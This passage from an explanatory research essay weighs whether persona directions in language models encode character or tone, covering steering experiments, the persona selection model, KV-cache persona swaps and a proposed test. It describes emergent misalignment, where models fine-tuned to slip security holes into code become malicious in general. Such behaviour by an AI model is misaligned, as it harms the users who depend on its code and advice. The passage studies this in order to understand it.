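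Next, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the sentences in different words. Before rewriting, the conscientiousness feature was active on 316 more high-trait sentences than low-trait ones, out of 500 each. After rewriting, the gap was 329. The gap for neuroticism fell from 274 to 151. The features therefore don't depend on exact wording, but they could still depend on a family of words, since a paraphrase of "empathy" is likely to be another warm word.

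The model's choices are a better test. The researchers gave it situations where it had to advise someone by picking one of several options. It picked the extraverted option 45% of the time without interference, 66% with the extraversion feature turned up and 40% with it turned down. The corresponding figures for neuroticism were 21%, 44% and 10%. For openness they hardly changed, at 52%, 54% and 52%. So at least two of the five features affect which advice the model gives. But the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, so a more anxious tone in the reasoning could have led to the more anxious choice.

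### Character or tone?

Marks and colleagues give the most developed account of why such directions exist. In their persona selection model, a language model learns characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character, so training on a reply to a prompt moves the Assistant towards the kind of person who would give that reply to that prompt.

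This account explains emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so a model trained on such code becomes more malicious in general. The account also explains why the damage largely disappears if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. The replies are the same, but writing insecure code on request shows only that the writer follows instructions. This bears on where the persona is located, because training on identical reply tokens produced different characters depending on the prompts that preceded them.

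On the rival reading, the directions only track tone, and the model's conduct follows from how it talks. Evil replies are usually hostile as well as harmful, so an average over them will contain hostility. Adding that average to the activations may give the model a hostile tone, and what it writes later then fits that tone. Something similar could have happened when training for warmth also made models less accurate.

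The insecure code result is hard for the rival account to explain, because code has very little tone. The persona selection model also has trouble with some cases. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 computed that it was, but began its answer with "No" and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, which the model failed to combine with a knowledgeable character. This looks very much like a habit attached to the first word of a reply. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate the support for the persona selection model.

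Evidence from choices that models make without writing a reply suggests that the persona is more a matter of character than tone. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues added short first-person moral reflections to about 10% of the documents that a small model learned from. One version had them throughout pretraining and another only near the end, and both then had the same post-training. The researchers tested both on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, comparing the probabilities of two options so that the models wrote nothing. At 3 billion parameters, the version with reflections throughout pretraining was about 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky option. Both versions had learned to talk like an assistant from the same replies, so a difference in conversational style is unlikely to explain the gap.

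A model's internal state can also resemble a persona's without the reply expressing that persona. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play a terse, deadpan nurse and replaced layers of its key-value cache with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate. When they replaced layers 1 to 8, the stored values in those layers closely matched the graduate's, but the reply contained none of the graduate's typical phrases. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced many of those phrases and kept the text varied. Replacing every layer produced more of them, along with repetitions such as "three months, three months, three months".

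The experiment used one pair of characters, one question about a sourdough starter and ten short replies per condition. The list of typical phrases mixed signs of manner, such as "um" and "I'm so sorry", with facts about the character, such as her name and the word "bootcamp", so a high count could reflect her manner, her biography or both. One control used exactly the same words for both characters, so only the system prompts differed. Exchanging the caches still shifted the later internal state towards the graduate, so the state reflected more than the words of the reply, although a description of the graduate was still in the prompt.

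A test that separates character from tone would vary the two independently. Take the person who wants to leave a secure job to open a bakery, and write four system prompts that ask for warm or cold replies recommending that they go ahead or wait. Record the activations h at the last token before the reply. The direction for tone is then

t = ½ [h(warm, go) + h(warm, wait) − h(cold, go) − h(cold, wait)].

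Next, give the same plain prompt to a model trained to be warm and cautious and to its predecessor, and call the difference in their activations s. Removing the part of s that lies along t leaves

r = s − (s · t / t · t) t.

One test is to add r to the predecessor and ask for a single word, "go" or "wait", so that a tone has no room to build up. If the predecessor chooses "wait" more often across many such decisions, not only the bakery one, the training stored some caution apart from the warmth. If only the part of r along t has any effect, the rival reading is probably right for that persona. Repeating the measurement after 10, 100 and 200 tokens of neutral text would show whether the difference lasts once the reply is under way.
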